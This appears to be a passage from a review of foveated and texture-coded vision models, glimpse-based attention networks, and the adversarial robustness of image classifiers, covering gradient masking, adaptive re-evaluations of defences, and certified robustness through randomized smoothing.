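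The networks sorted photographs into 20 scene categories, such as bedroom, bridge, forest path and skyscraper, with 4,500 training and 250 test images per category. Deza and Konkle trained 80 networks, ten AlexNets and ten ResNet18s on each of the four kinds of image. Each set of four networks, one per kind of image, started with the same random weights, so differences in starting weights could not explain the results.

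#### What the networks learned

When tested on the kind of image they had trained on, AlexNet and ResNet18 networks with a textured periphery were about as accurate as the reference networks and more accurate than both blurred groups. A textured periphery therefore preserves most of the information needed to recognise a scene, even when the texture is strong enough for people to notice.

The advantage of texture coding over blur depends partly on how one defines an equal loss of information. The table compares each kind of image with the reference images.

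| Measure | Texture | Foveated blur | Uniform blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (1 means identical) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mean squared error (0 means identical) | 977 | 507 | 459 |
| Mutual information (higher means more shared) | 1.40 | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| DISTS (0 means identical) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS (0 means identical) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Deza and Konkle emphasise that the textured images have more squared error and less mutual information, which should put networks trained on them at a disadvantage. But squared error heavily penalises a sharp edge that has moved by a few pixels, even if a network could still use it. DISTS and LPIPS compare images by the features of a deep network, and on these measures the textured images are much closer to the originals. An image classifier also relies on learned features, so the textured images may have kept more of the features it uses.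 Matching the images on DISTS would have required weaker blur, which might have narrowed the gap in accuracy.

Networks trained on textured or reference images did better when only high spatial frequencies (fine detail) remained, while networks trained on either kind of blur did better with low frequencies. The result for foveated blur is somewhat surprising, because those networks saw an intact centre and learned some filters for fine stripes, though their later layers apparently made little use of them. Sensitivity to fine detail is not always an advantage, since removing the high-frequency filters from a VOneNet had made it more accurate on noisy and blurred images.

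To test robustness to occlusion, Deza and Konkle covered increasingly large parts of the image from the left, from the top, at the centre or around the edge. In every case, networks with a textured periphery were much more accurate than those with a blurred one and nearly as accurate as the reference networks. Texture therefore preserved the reference networks' robustness to occlusion but did not clearly add to it. They also covered the images after the front-end had processed them, so texture from the hidden area could already have influenced the visible pixels.

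The last test used hybrid images with one kind of scene in the centre and another in the surround. Both foveated groups chose the central scene more often than the reference and uniformly blurred groups did, as people also tend to. Blur and texture had the same effect, so the centre bias must come from the difference between centre and surround, not from texture coding. Deza and Konkle had expected the networks to rely more on the surround, where training had exposed them to distortion.

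#### The same transform on video from people's viewpoint

Scenes are well suited to texture coding, because a patch of leaves or waves can reveal the scene's category wherever it lies. Diaz and Henderson (2026), in *VEDB SimCLR ResNet-18 – Periph-NF*, applied the same transform, also at a scale of 0.4, to frames from head-mounted cameras that tracked the wearer's gaze. They covered the area around the point of gaze with a grey disc, then trained one network on the remaining periphery and another on a textured version of it. Each network learned without labels, by matching two altered copies of the same frame. They then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their output.

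| Test | Whole frame | Periphery | Textured periphery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes), accuracy | 25.6 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
| VGGFace2 (faces), accuracy | 5.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Categories of the videos, macro-F1 | 42.2 | 36.6 | 30.9 |

All figures are percentages, and macro-F1 gives each category equal weight. Texture made almost no difference for scenes, which agrees with Deza and Konkle, but it lowered the score on the videos' own categories by 5.6 points. Diaz and Henderson trained each network only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The transform also distorted the grey disc by mistake, so the last two columns differ in more than peripheral texture.

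### Does texture coding protect against attack?

Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module in a CNN*, built the texture transform into VGG-11, another standard network. They trained networks from ten random starting points on 20 kinds of scene and on 20 kinds of object, then attacked them with PGD. The transform significantly improved robustness for scenes, especially at the point in training when error on new images was lowest, but the improvement for objects was not statistically significant. This difference makes sense because texture coding disrupts how parts fit together, which usually matters more for recognising objects than scenes. It also makes the result less relevant to the object-recognition tests used to evaluate VOneNets and R-Blur.

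Distorting a network's features in any direction might help, so Gant and colleagues added controls that distort them in directions unrelated to texture. Gant's code, *Foveated Texture Transform (FTT) Module for a CNN*, includes a "random" and a "fixed" version alongside the texture one. The gain for scenes supports texture coding only to the extent that it exceeds the gain from these controls. This comparison matters more than the one with an unmodified network, because random noise alone provided much of the robustness of R-Blur. The transform also contains noise, which can make PGD an unreliable test of robustness.

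Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, asked whether adversarial training leads a network to discard the same information as human peripheral vision. They took two ResNet-50s, one trained normally and one adversarially, and started from noise to synthesise images that matched a photograph's features in the second-to-last layer. They used about 100 photographs from each of nine groups of animals. Images from the normally trained network looked nothing like the photographs, while those from the adversarially trained network looked like scrambled versions of them.

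For comparison, Harrington and Deza made "texforms", which keep a photograph's coarse structure and local texture, following Freeman and Simoncelli's model. They chose the pooling scale and the simulated point of gaze so that the texforms were about as distorted as the adversarially trained network's images, as measured by DISTS. Both kinds of image stayed the same wherever they appeared in the visual field.

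Twelve people did two tasks while looking at a fixed point. In the first, they saw three peripheral images in succession, each for 100 milliseconds, and picked the odd one out (chance was 33.3%). In the second, they saw an image at the centre of gaze for 100 milliseconds and, after a one-second mask, chose which of two peripheral images matched it (chance was 50%). The images were 6.67 degrees wide. Some trials paired an original photograph with a synthesised image, and others paired two synthesised images.

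People almost always noticed the difference between a photograph and the normally trained network's image, at every eccentricity. When both images came from that network, people were close to chance at telling them apart, as Wallis and colleagues had warned would happen with patches of noise. With images from the adversarially trained network, accuracy fell as eccentricity increased and approached chance slightly beyond 30 degrees, and the decline for texforms was very similar. Thomas Wallis, who led the study of scene-like photographs, also calls the two patterns qualitatively similar in MIT CSAIL's *The benefits of peripheral vision for machines*.

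The similarity is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it appears. Any moderate distortion becomes harder to see farther from gaze, and Harrington and Deza had already matched the texforms' distortion to that of the network's images. The normally trained network's images were too unlike the photographs to control for this. Blurred or otherwise distorted images with the same DISTS score would have shown whether the decline is specific to texture. However, the adversarially trained network classified texforms correctly almost twice as often as the normally trained one, which suggests a more specific connection.

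A textured periphery would not necessarily make a network robust, even if adversarial training produces texture-like features. Harrington and Deza suggest that people become robust by learning to recognise the same object in central and peripheral vision as they move their eyes, but they did not train a network this way in their experiment.

### People and detectors with the same peripheral information

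COCO-Periph lets researchers compare networks with people when both have only the information that peripheral vision keeps. Harrington and colleagues applied a modified Texture Tiling Model to COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. In the usual model, pooling regions grow with distance from a chosen point of gaze. Their version uses regions of one size throughout each image, so every part looks as it would at 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees from the point of gaze. Researchers can join parts of several such images to simulate any point of gaze without repeating the synthesis, which took over six months of computing time.

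The networks were object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object. The score was average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or places boxes inaccurately.

| Detector | Original | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-FocalNet-Large | 58.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned on COCO-Periph | 36.1 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
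| Faster R-CNN, trained from scratch on COCO-Periph | 33.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |

These scores exaggerate the detectors' difficulty, because texture synthesis can move an object without moving the box used for scoring. Harrington and colleagues therefore designed a simpler task to compare models with people. They took 26 photographs and digitally removed one object from a copy of each. Ten people looked at a point 5 to 20 degrees from the object's location, while an eye tracker monitored their gaze, and said which of the two versions contained the object.

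The detectors received texture versions of the same pairs. An answer counted as correct if the detector's total score for objects near the right place was higher when the object was present than when it was absent. The detector did not have to identify the object, and the target area grew with eccentricity to allow for movement. Both rules made the task easier.

People still did better than the detectors on all the images. Harrington and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 75%, halfway between chance and perfect performance, at an eccentricity more than 5 degrees greater for people than for the detectors. People's accuracy declined gradually, whereas many detectors did well at 5 degrees and then dropped sharply to chance. The texture images are unlikely to have simply lost too much information, because in a control experiment people did about as well with them as they had with the originals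 in peripheral vision.

Training Faster R-CNN from scratch on COCO-Periph extended its 75% point by nearly 5 degrees, so unfamiliarity with textured images had caused part of the gap. The network improved mainly at finding objects. When Harrington and colleagues supplied the correct location and asked only for the object's identity, the retrained network did worse than the original. They note that finding objects without identifying them is useful for deciding where to look next.

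The training barely changed robustness to common corruptions. Average precision over 15 corruptions was 17.3 for the original Faster R-CNN, 17.5 after fine-tuning and 16.7 after training from scratch, although the paper describes the network trained from scratch as slightly better than the original. The clearest gain was on elastic warping, where training from scratch raised the score from 11.9 to 15.0. Scores fell slightly on noise and contrast changes. Texture synthesis shifts small parts of an image around, much like elastic warping, so the network again improved most on damage that resembled its training images.

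Texture models were motivated by the effect of clutter on peripheral vision, but the detectors did not clearly show this effect. People found objects less well in photographs that contained many other objects, and better when the target was large. Neither factor had a clear effect on the detectors, even after training on COCO-Periph. The number of labelled objects is a crude measure of clutter, and the detectors failed at such low eccentricities that clutter could hardly make them worse. Still, an input that reproduces the information loss behind crowding was not enough to make these networks sensitive to clutter in the way people are.

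## What do eye-movement-like glimpses add?

R-Blur averages its predictions over several fixations, but its classifier does not influence where they fall. Glimpse models choose each new fixation based on earlier glimpses, much as people do when they move their eyes. They could benefit from combining several views, choosing good locations or carrying information from one glimpse to the next, and most experiments change all three at once. The best-supported benefit comes from choosing where to look when the object is small or off-centre. Glimpses alone have given almost no protection against adversarial attacks.

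### The recurrent attention model

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) described a model that much later work builds on. The model is a recurrent network, which runs in steps and updates an internal state, here 256 numbers, at each step.

At the start of each step, the glimpse sensor cuts several square patches around the current location. The smallest might be 12 pixels wide, and each of the others is twice as wide as the one before. The sensor shrinks them all to 12 by 12 pixels. With three patches, a glimpse covers an area 48 pixels wide using 432 numbers, with full detail only in the middle. A small network combines these numbers with the coordinates of the location into a vector g that describes both what was there and where it was.

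The model then mixes the new glimpse into its state h:

h_t = max(0, A·h_{t−1} + B·g_t + c)

Training sets the weights A, B and c. Another layer uses the new state to calculate the centre of a bell curve over image positions, and the model draws the location of its next glimpse at random from that curve. After the last glimpse, a classifier turns the final state into a label.

The random draw makes training difficult. Backpropagation, the usual method, calculates how a slight change to each weight would change the error. It cannot do this through a random choice of location, because the error does not reveal what the sensor would have picked up a few pixels to the left. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained the choice of location by trial and error, with a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. The reward R is 1 if the final label is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each location l_t, the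 weights change in proportion to

(R − b_t) · ∇ log p(l_t | h_t)

The second factor is the direction of weight change that makes the chosen location more probable. The baseline b_t, a learned prediction of the reward, makes individual updates vary less without changing their average. Only the layer that chooses locations learns this way. The rest of the model learns from the correct labels by backpropagation.

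Suppose the image is 60 pixels wide and contains a handwritten 7 at the lower right. Coordinates run from −1 to 1, so a distance of 0.1 is 3 pixels.

1. The first location is random and falls at the upper left. The sharp patch is blank, but the widest patch contains a smudge at its lower right corner. The state now favours that direction, and the bell curve for the next location has its centre at 0.4 horizontally. The model draws 0.5.
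2. The sharp patch now shows a horizontal bar, which could belong to a 5 or a 7. The next location lies below it.
3. The third glimpse shows a single slanted stroke, and the classifier answers "7".

The reward is 1. If the baseline was 0.6, the first factor in the update is 0.4. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope of log p with respect to the centre is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.1² = 10, so the update pushes the centre to the right with a strength of 4, towards the location that led to success. After a wrong answer, it would have pushed the centre to the left with a strength of 6. A small learning rate scales down both updates. Every location in the sequence gets the same reward, including useless ones, so it takes many images to tell which choices were good.

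Mnih and colleagues tested the model on handwritten digits placed at random on a larger canvas, with and without fragments of other digits as clutter. The table gives the error in per cent. The ordinary network had a single layer of convolutional filters and about as many parameters as the glimpse model.

| Images | Ordinary network | 4 glimpses | 6 glimpses | 8 glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pixels wide, no clutter | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 1.84 |
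| 60 pixels wide, clutter | 7.83 | 7.1 | 5.88 | 5.23 |
| 100 pixels wide, more clutter | 16.51 | 14.95 | 11.58 | 10.83 |

Glimpses helped most with clutter, which the model could avoid by looking elsewhere. They reduced the input only slightly on the 60-by-60-pixel images, from 3,600 values for the whole image to 3,456 for eight glimpses. But the computation needed for each glimpse stays nearly the same as images grow.

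These results don't show that the model chose its locations well. The only random control used a single 8-by-8-pixel glimpse of a centred digit, which gave an error of 42.85%. The error fell to 6.27% with a second glimpse at a location the model chose. A second random glimpse would also have reduced the error, but Mnih and colleagues did not report by how much.

### From digits to photographs

Trial and error works poorly on ImageNet because an untrained model almost never picks the right label out of 1,000 and earns a reward. In *Saccader*, Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) therefore trained in stages. They first trained a network to classify patches of 77 by 77 pixels. They then trained a second network to rank the patches by the classifier's strongest response, which gave it a reasonable starting policy. They applied REINFORCE last, with six glimpses per image.

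Saccader's memory is much simpler than that of the recurrent attention model. It records which locations the model has visited, to keep it from returning to them. The final answer is the average of the classifier's scores at the chosen locations. The basic version saves no computation, because it calculates features at all 361 possible locations before choosing among them. A larger version sends only the chosen patches to a stronger classifier. With six glimpses, that classifier processed 29.5% of the image and reached 75.0% top-1 accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues note that this accuracy was still below that of the best ordinary networks of the time.

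FoveaTer, first released in 2021, brought sequences of fixations to vision transformers. According to *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, FoveaTer chooses each new fixation from the attention weights in its last layer, which the network calculates anyway. It has to run again for every fixation, which makes it slow.

*Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) returned to trial and error with a more informative reward. Its framework, AdaptiveNN, first takes a quick pass over a shrunken copy of the image, then examines small patches at full detail. It rewards each look in proportion to how much that look reduces the classification loss, a graded measure of error. If one look lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.8 and the next lowers it to 0.7, the first reward is 12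 times the second. The first look also gets some credit for the improvement that followed it.

AdaptiveNN can also stop early. A value network predicts how much the loss would fall with further glimpses, and the model answers once the predicted reduction drops below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces computation without retraining.

| Task | Ordinary network, GFLOPs | AdaptiveNN at about the same accuracy, GFLOPs |
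|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DeiT-S (81.6%) | 15.5 | 2.86 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (79.1%) | 12.1 | 3.37 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 (90.2%) | about 76 | about 2.7 |

The saving was largest for traffic signs, which take up a tiny part of a 1,280-pixel-wide road scene, although that test used only 648 images. AdaptiveNN did better than the foveated networks of Killick and colleagues and of Blauch and colleagues, which were less accurate than a full-resolution network with similar computation. Part of its advantage comes from using less computation on easy images, which does not require a fovea. Wang and colleagues report that AdaptiveNN also beat networks designed only to stop early.

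### Selecting image patches in a single pass

The Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), from July 2026, replaces the sequence of fixations with a selection of image patches inside each transformer block. It gives every patch features at three scales, so each patch also carries some information about its surroundings. A single layer then calculates two scores per patch, and the block processes the patch if the first score is higher. Otherwise the patch passes unchanged to the next block, which makes its own selection. During training, a penalty keeps the share of selected patches close to a chosen target.

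*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* acknowledges that its design is only loosely biological. All patches have the same mixture of scales, so resolution does not fall with eccentricity, and there is no sequence of glimpses. The design allows a clean ablation of token selection, because at a 100% budget FDT keeps the multi-scale features without selecting among tokens. The table gives percentage accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories. The tint column tests whether models rely on a colour shortcut, since each category had its own tint in training and the test images had none.

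| Network | Clean | Attacks | Corruptions | Tint removed | Billion operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9 | 26.3 | 56.0 | 53.5 | 4.60 |
| FDT, 100% budget | 84.5 | 32.5 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 4.63 |
| FDT, 50% budget | 81.9 | 33.3 | 57.8 | 56.5 | 3.01 |
| FDT, 20% budget | 75.4 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 2.09 |

The 27% gain under attack that the paper highlights is a relative rise, from 26.3% to 33.3%. Multi-scale features alone account for nearly all of it. Selecting half of the patches cut computation by about a third but lost most of the improvement on corruptions and the tint test. These results therefore give little support to the idea that a network becomes more reliable by ignoring unimportant regions.

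Budgets below 50% raised accuracy under attack further, to 36.8% at a budget of 40% and 40.1% at 30%, but the attacks may not have exposed all of the network's weakness. FDT selects patches by comparing two scores, which gives an attacker no gradient for changing the selection. The researchers used a smooth substitute for the comparison in training but not in the attacks. At the 20% budget, accuracy was 46.7% under a ten-step attack and 32.0% under a one-step attack with the same limit. The ten-step attack is stronger and should have reduced accuracy more, as it did with the standard DeiT-S. At the 50% budget, the most effective attack at an L∞ limit of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 3.1%.

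### Averaging, choosing and remembering

Random fixations without memory isolate the benefit of averaging. When Blauch and colleagues went from one such fixation to three on ImageNet, their small foveated transformer gained 3.5 points, a uniform network with about as many samples gained 3.3, and a log-polar one gained 5.1. Most of this gain does not depend on a fovea, and the two extra fixations triple the computation. Judging by the coarse-fixation control in the work of Vuyyuru and colleagues, about half of the retinal model's gain on clean ImageNet pictures also came from averaging.

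Elsayed and colleagues measured the benefit of choosing where to look by keeping the number of glimpses constant and changing only their locations. They compared Saccader's learned policy with policies that chose random locations, the most prominent edges, or the patches to which the classifier responded most strongly. The random and edge-based policies did poorly. Choosing the strongest responses worked much better than choosing at random, but the glimpses clustered around one or two features, so further glimpses added little. Saccader spread its glimpses more widely and was the most accurate, even when all the policies covered the same share of the image. The comparison slightly favours Saccader because the last stage of training also adapted its classifier to its own glimpses.

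Wang and colleagues ran similar controls with AdaptiveNN. With the same number of fixations, choosing their locations by reinforcement learning worked better than every other method tested, especially when there were only a few fixations. Two alternative ways of training the choice did hardly better than random locations. Each additional fixation raised accuracy, but by less than the one before.

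R-Blur seems to contradict this, since fixations predicted from human gaze did no better than five fixed points. But R-Blur always processes the whole image, and its five fixed points already cover most places where a large, roughly centred object could be. The traffic signs and Killick and colleagues' randomly placed digits are harder to find. Choosing where to look therefore helps more when fixed points would miss more of the relevant detail.

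The evidence that memory across glimpses helps is the weakest. Elsayed and colleagues compared Saccader with DRAM, a successor to the recurrent attention model that carries information from each glimpse to the next. Saccader only averages its scores, yet it was more accurate on ImageNet. DRAM also got worse when it took more glimpses than in training, whereas Saccader kept working. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not show that memory is useless. Blauch and colleagues also found in pilot tests that averaging random fixations did at least as well as learned integration.

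Naming the object in a photograph may not require much memory, because one good view is usually enough. Visual search requires more, because the model must keep track of what it has found. Wang and colleagues tested AdaptiveNN by having it locate a specified set of digits among six to ten scattered across an image. It found exactly the right set about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for earlier recurrent models. But all of these models have memory, so something else must explain the difference. The comparison lacks a control model that chooses the same locations but retains nothing from one glimpse to the next.

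### Do glimpses protect against attack?

Luo and colleagues suggested in 2015 that models like the recurrent attention model might resist adversarial perturbations because they combine several fixations. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2019 on 3,906 ImageNet pictures, with an L∞ limit of 2/255. They used PGD and SPSA, an attack that needs no gradient. SPSA changes all the pixels slightly at random, measures how the output changes, and estimates over many trials which direction increases the error. It was allowed up to 819,200 predictions per image. The results are given as percentages.

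| Network | Clean | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| DRAM | 66.6 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Saccader's patch classifier, whole image | 72.0 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

At least one attack reduced each network's accuracy to below 1%. The choice of location has no gradient, but the classifier's gradient was enough for PGD. Saccader's choice of location is also deterministic at test time. Elsayed and colleagues concede that random glimpses might help, though an attacker could prepare for many of them at once, as with Luo and colleagues' crops.

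The main claim to the contrary comes from *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which presents a recurrent network modelled on the eye and the brain. The network was also tested with PGD and SPSA. Unlike Saccader, it uses log-polar sampling, so even if the result holds, the robustness may come from the sampling rather than the glimpses. If the network's gaze varies at random, a convincing attack would also have to average over many gaze paths, as Dapello and colleagues averaged over the noise in VOneNets.

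### Robots that direct their gaze

Eye movements are more useful to a robot than to an image classifier, because the robot's surroundings change as it acts and it often needs fine detail in just one place. Blauch and colleagues cite two robot systems from 2025, including *Look, Focus, Act*, as recent successes for learned gaze. Both process the image at a few separate resolutions instead of a continuous range, and their cameras still record everything in full detail.

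*EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) describes a robot that performs precise manipulation without wrist cameras. Its input is a set of nested crops around the fixation point, similar to those of the 2014 glimpse sensor, but a small version of the pretrained transformer DINOv3 processes them. The gripper policy imitates demonstrations. The separate gaze policy is an actor-critic agent, in which one part chooses actions and another predicts their value, as the baseline does in the recurrent attention model.

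The robot carries little information from one glimpse to the next. Its gripper policy uses only the current frame and receives the fixation point as a direction and a distance. The gaze policy also receives the last three gaze directions, which keeps the gaze steady. The robot's gaze therefore affects its movements mainly through what it sees at that moment.

Wang and colleagues added AdaptiveNN to a model that follows instructions in everyday language to move objects with a simulated robot arm. The modified model completed as many subtasks in a row as the original did, using 4.4 to 5.9 times less computation, and it used more fixations when a movement required precision. Like the other savings, this is evidence of efficiency, not of more human-like vision.

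### Are the learned gaze patterns human-like?

Wang and colleagues compared AdaptiveNN with people on SALICON, a collection of photographs that about 60 people each viewed freely for five seconds. They measured how often people looked inside the regions AdaptiveNN selected. On their scale, random regions score 0 and regions chosen by following one typical person score 1. AdaptiveNN scored slightly above 1, though it had learned only to classify ImageNet pictures. Regions chosen by simple rules, or from maps of what influences an ordinary classifier, scored between −0.1 and 0.4.

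A network can score above 1 without being more humanlike than a person. Viewers have individual habits, so a model that always picks the most popular regions can match the group better than any single viewer does. The measure also pools all viewers and ignores the order of their fixations, so it compares where they looked rather than their scanpaths.

Wang and colleagues then showed 39 people pairs of gaze patterns, one human and one from AdaptiveNN, and asked which came from the machine. The participants were right 50% to 51% of the time, about as often as when both patterns were human. They spotted random patterns at least 80% of the time. The test rules out obvious differences, but people might miss subtle ones because they have little practice judging gaze patterns.

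FDT's scanpaths are even less comparable. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* shows them next to a classic recording of human eye movements, with numbers marking the order, but in FDT the numbers refer to successive blocks of the network rather than successive moments of looking.

A model that looks where people look may still make different mistakes. The closest evidence of a link is that AdaptiveNN's estimates of difficulty correlated with ten people's ratings at 0.54 to 0.80 on six ImageNet categories. But an ordinary network's confidence might also correlate with those ratings, and two observers can find the same picture hard even if only one of them gets it right.

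Researchers could test whether human-like gaze leads to human-like errors by giving three versions of one network human, learned or random fixations, matching the versions for accuracy, and measuring each one's error consistency with people. They would need new human data, because the people in the distortion experiments of Geirhos and colleagues saw each picture too briefly to look around.

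## How much of the robustness comes from noise, blur or weak testing?

Several of the designs described so far resist small adversarial attacks, but perhaps for reasons that have little to do with vision. The attacks may have been too weak, noise in the models may provide most of the robustness, or the front-end may only discard the fine detail that the attacks rely on. Each explanation fits some of the evidence, though discarding fine detail gives little protection by itself. Weak attacks can account for nearly all of a design's apparent robustness, and noise accounts for most of the robustness of VOneNets and R-Blur.

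### How an attack can fail against a fragile network

PGD follows the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel affects the network's error. If a defence makes the gradient useless, PGD fails even though small perturbations that would fool the network still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three causes and a way around each.

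Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. An attacker can run the step as normal but calculate the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged. Other defences repeat a computation so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes, but an attacker can rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the loop. Randomised defences give a different gradient on every run, so any single gradient may point the wrong way.

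Against a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. It relies on the identity

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

where x is the image, t a random transformation, f the classifier's output and E the average over draws. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the error with an average slope of 1, but that noise gives each measured slope a standard deviation of 10. One measurement has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of 100 measurements has a standard deviation of 1 and the right sign 84% of the time.

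Athalye and Carlini's group examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the group's attacks broke six completely and one partially. Adversarial training was not among the seven, and one adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with an L∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

Athalye and colleagues also warn that gradient masking is likely if a one-step attack beats one with many steps, if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, or if accuracy stays above zero however large the perturbation. Two designs described earlier, the gap-junction filter of Yue and colleagues and the Foveated Dynamic Transformer at its 20% budget, show the first of these signs. VOneNets passed the checks for these signs, so their robustness to small perturbations is probably real.

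According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), research on random defences must now include checks for masking. Standard checks can miss a weakness specific to one defence, so researchers also use adaptive attacks, which are designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that such attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break image defences unaided, treats automation as hard but achievable.

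### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

One defence shows how much an adaptive attack can change the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, based it partly on the eye's constant movement. Tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades shift the image on the retina, and larger movements bring an object onto regions with different sharpness and colour sensitivity. The brain therefore identifies an object from a stream of slightly different images, which they suggest makes human vision more robust.

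Their network receives such a set of images all at once. It takes four copies of a CIFAR picture at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges them to the same size and stacks them. Each copy has its own random noise, a shift of up to 3 pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. Resolution is uniform within each copy, so the network has no fovea.

The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. An attack that makes the last layer classify a picture of a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still favouring "dog". Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined their scores with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest remaining score from all of that label's scores. The third-highest result for each label becomes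 its final score.

If four of five layers score "dog" 4 and "car" 1, and an attack makes the fifth score them 0 and 20, a plain average favours "car" by 4.8 to 3.2. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves "dog" at 0 and "car" at −3 in four layers, and −20 and 0 in the fifth. It then compares the third-highest value for each class, which is 0 for "dog" and −3 for "car", so "dog" wins and the one attacked layer cannot decide the answer.

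Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Their network had no adversarial training, but its scores rivalled or beat those of the best adversarially trained networks. Perturbations computed against the network also looked like the target object instead of noise, which the researchers took as further evidence of robustness.

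In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it again at the same limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each of the three rows after plain PGD adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
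| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Perturbation computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, different error measure | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second strong attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The biggest single drop in robustness on CIFAR-10 came when the attack left out CrossMax while computing the perturbation. That perturbation still worked against the full defence, so CrossMax had mainly been masking the gradient. CrossMax uses the third-highest score, which depends largely on one layer at a time, and that layer can change at every step of an attack.

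Randomness was the other obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's error for small changes to an image, the surface was full of spikes, and it became much smoother when they fixed the random draws. They also retrained the final layer so that every image was certain to have a nearby perturbation that changed its label. The original attack found such a perturbation for only 60% of images, so this test would have exposed the attack's weakness before publication.

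The new figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the table shows the corrected results. The 72% version was not tested against the new attack because its models and training code were not public.

AutoAttack missed most of this network's failures, so its results are weaker evidence that other noisy, multi-resolution designs are robust. One such design is R-Blur, whose accuracy AutoAttack lowered by at most 3 points more than the standard attack did. R-Blur does have two advantages: its evaluation held the noise fixed, and it has no rule like CrossMax.

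### When noise guarantees robustness

Noise can also provide robustness that no attack can remove. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much for randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that Shah and colleagues applied to R-Blur. If the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of σ and the network gives the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

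R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The proof considers the least robust network that would still give these probabilities, which has a flat boundary between two labels. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.32, from the image. Moving the image 0.16 straight towards the boundary lowers the share of correct copies to 74%, and moving it 0.32 lowers the share to 50%, where the vote can change. The share falls no faster with a boundary of any other shape.

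The table shows the results that Cohen and colleagues obtained on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| L2 radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

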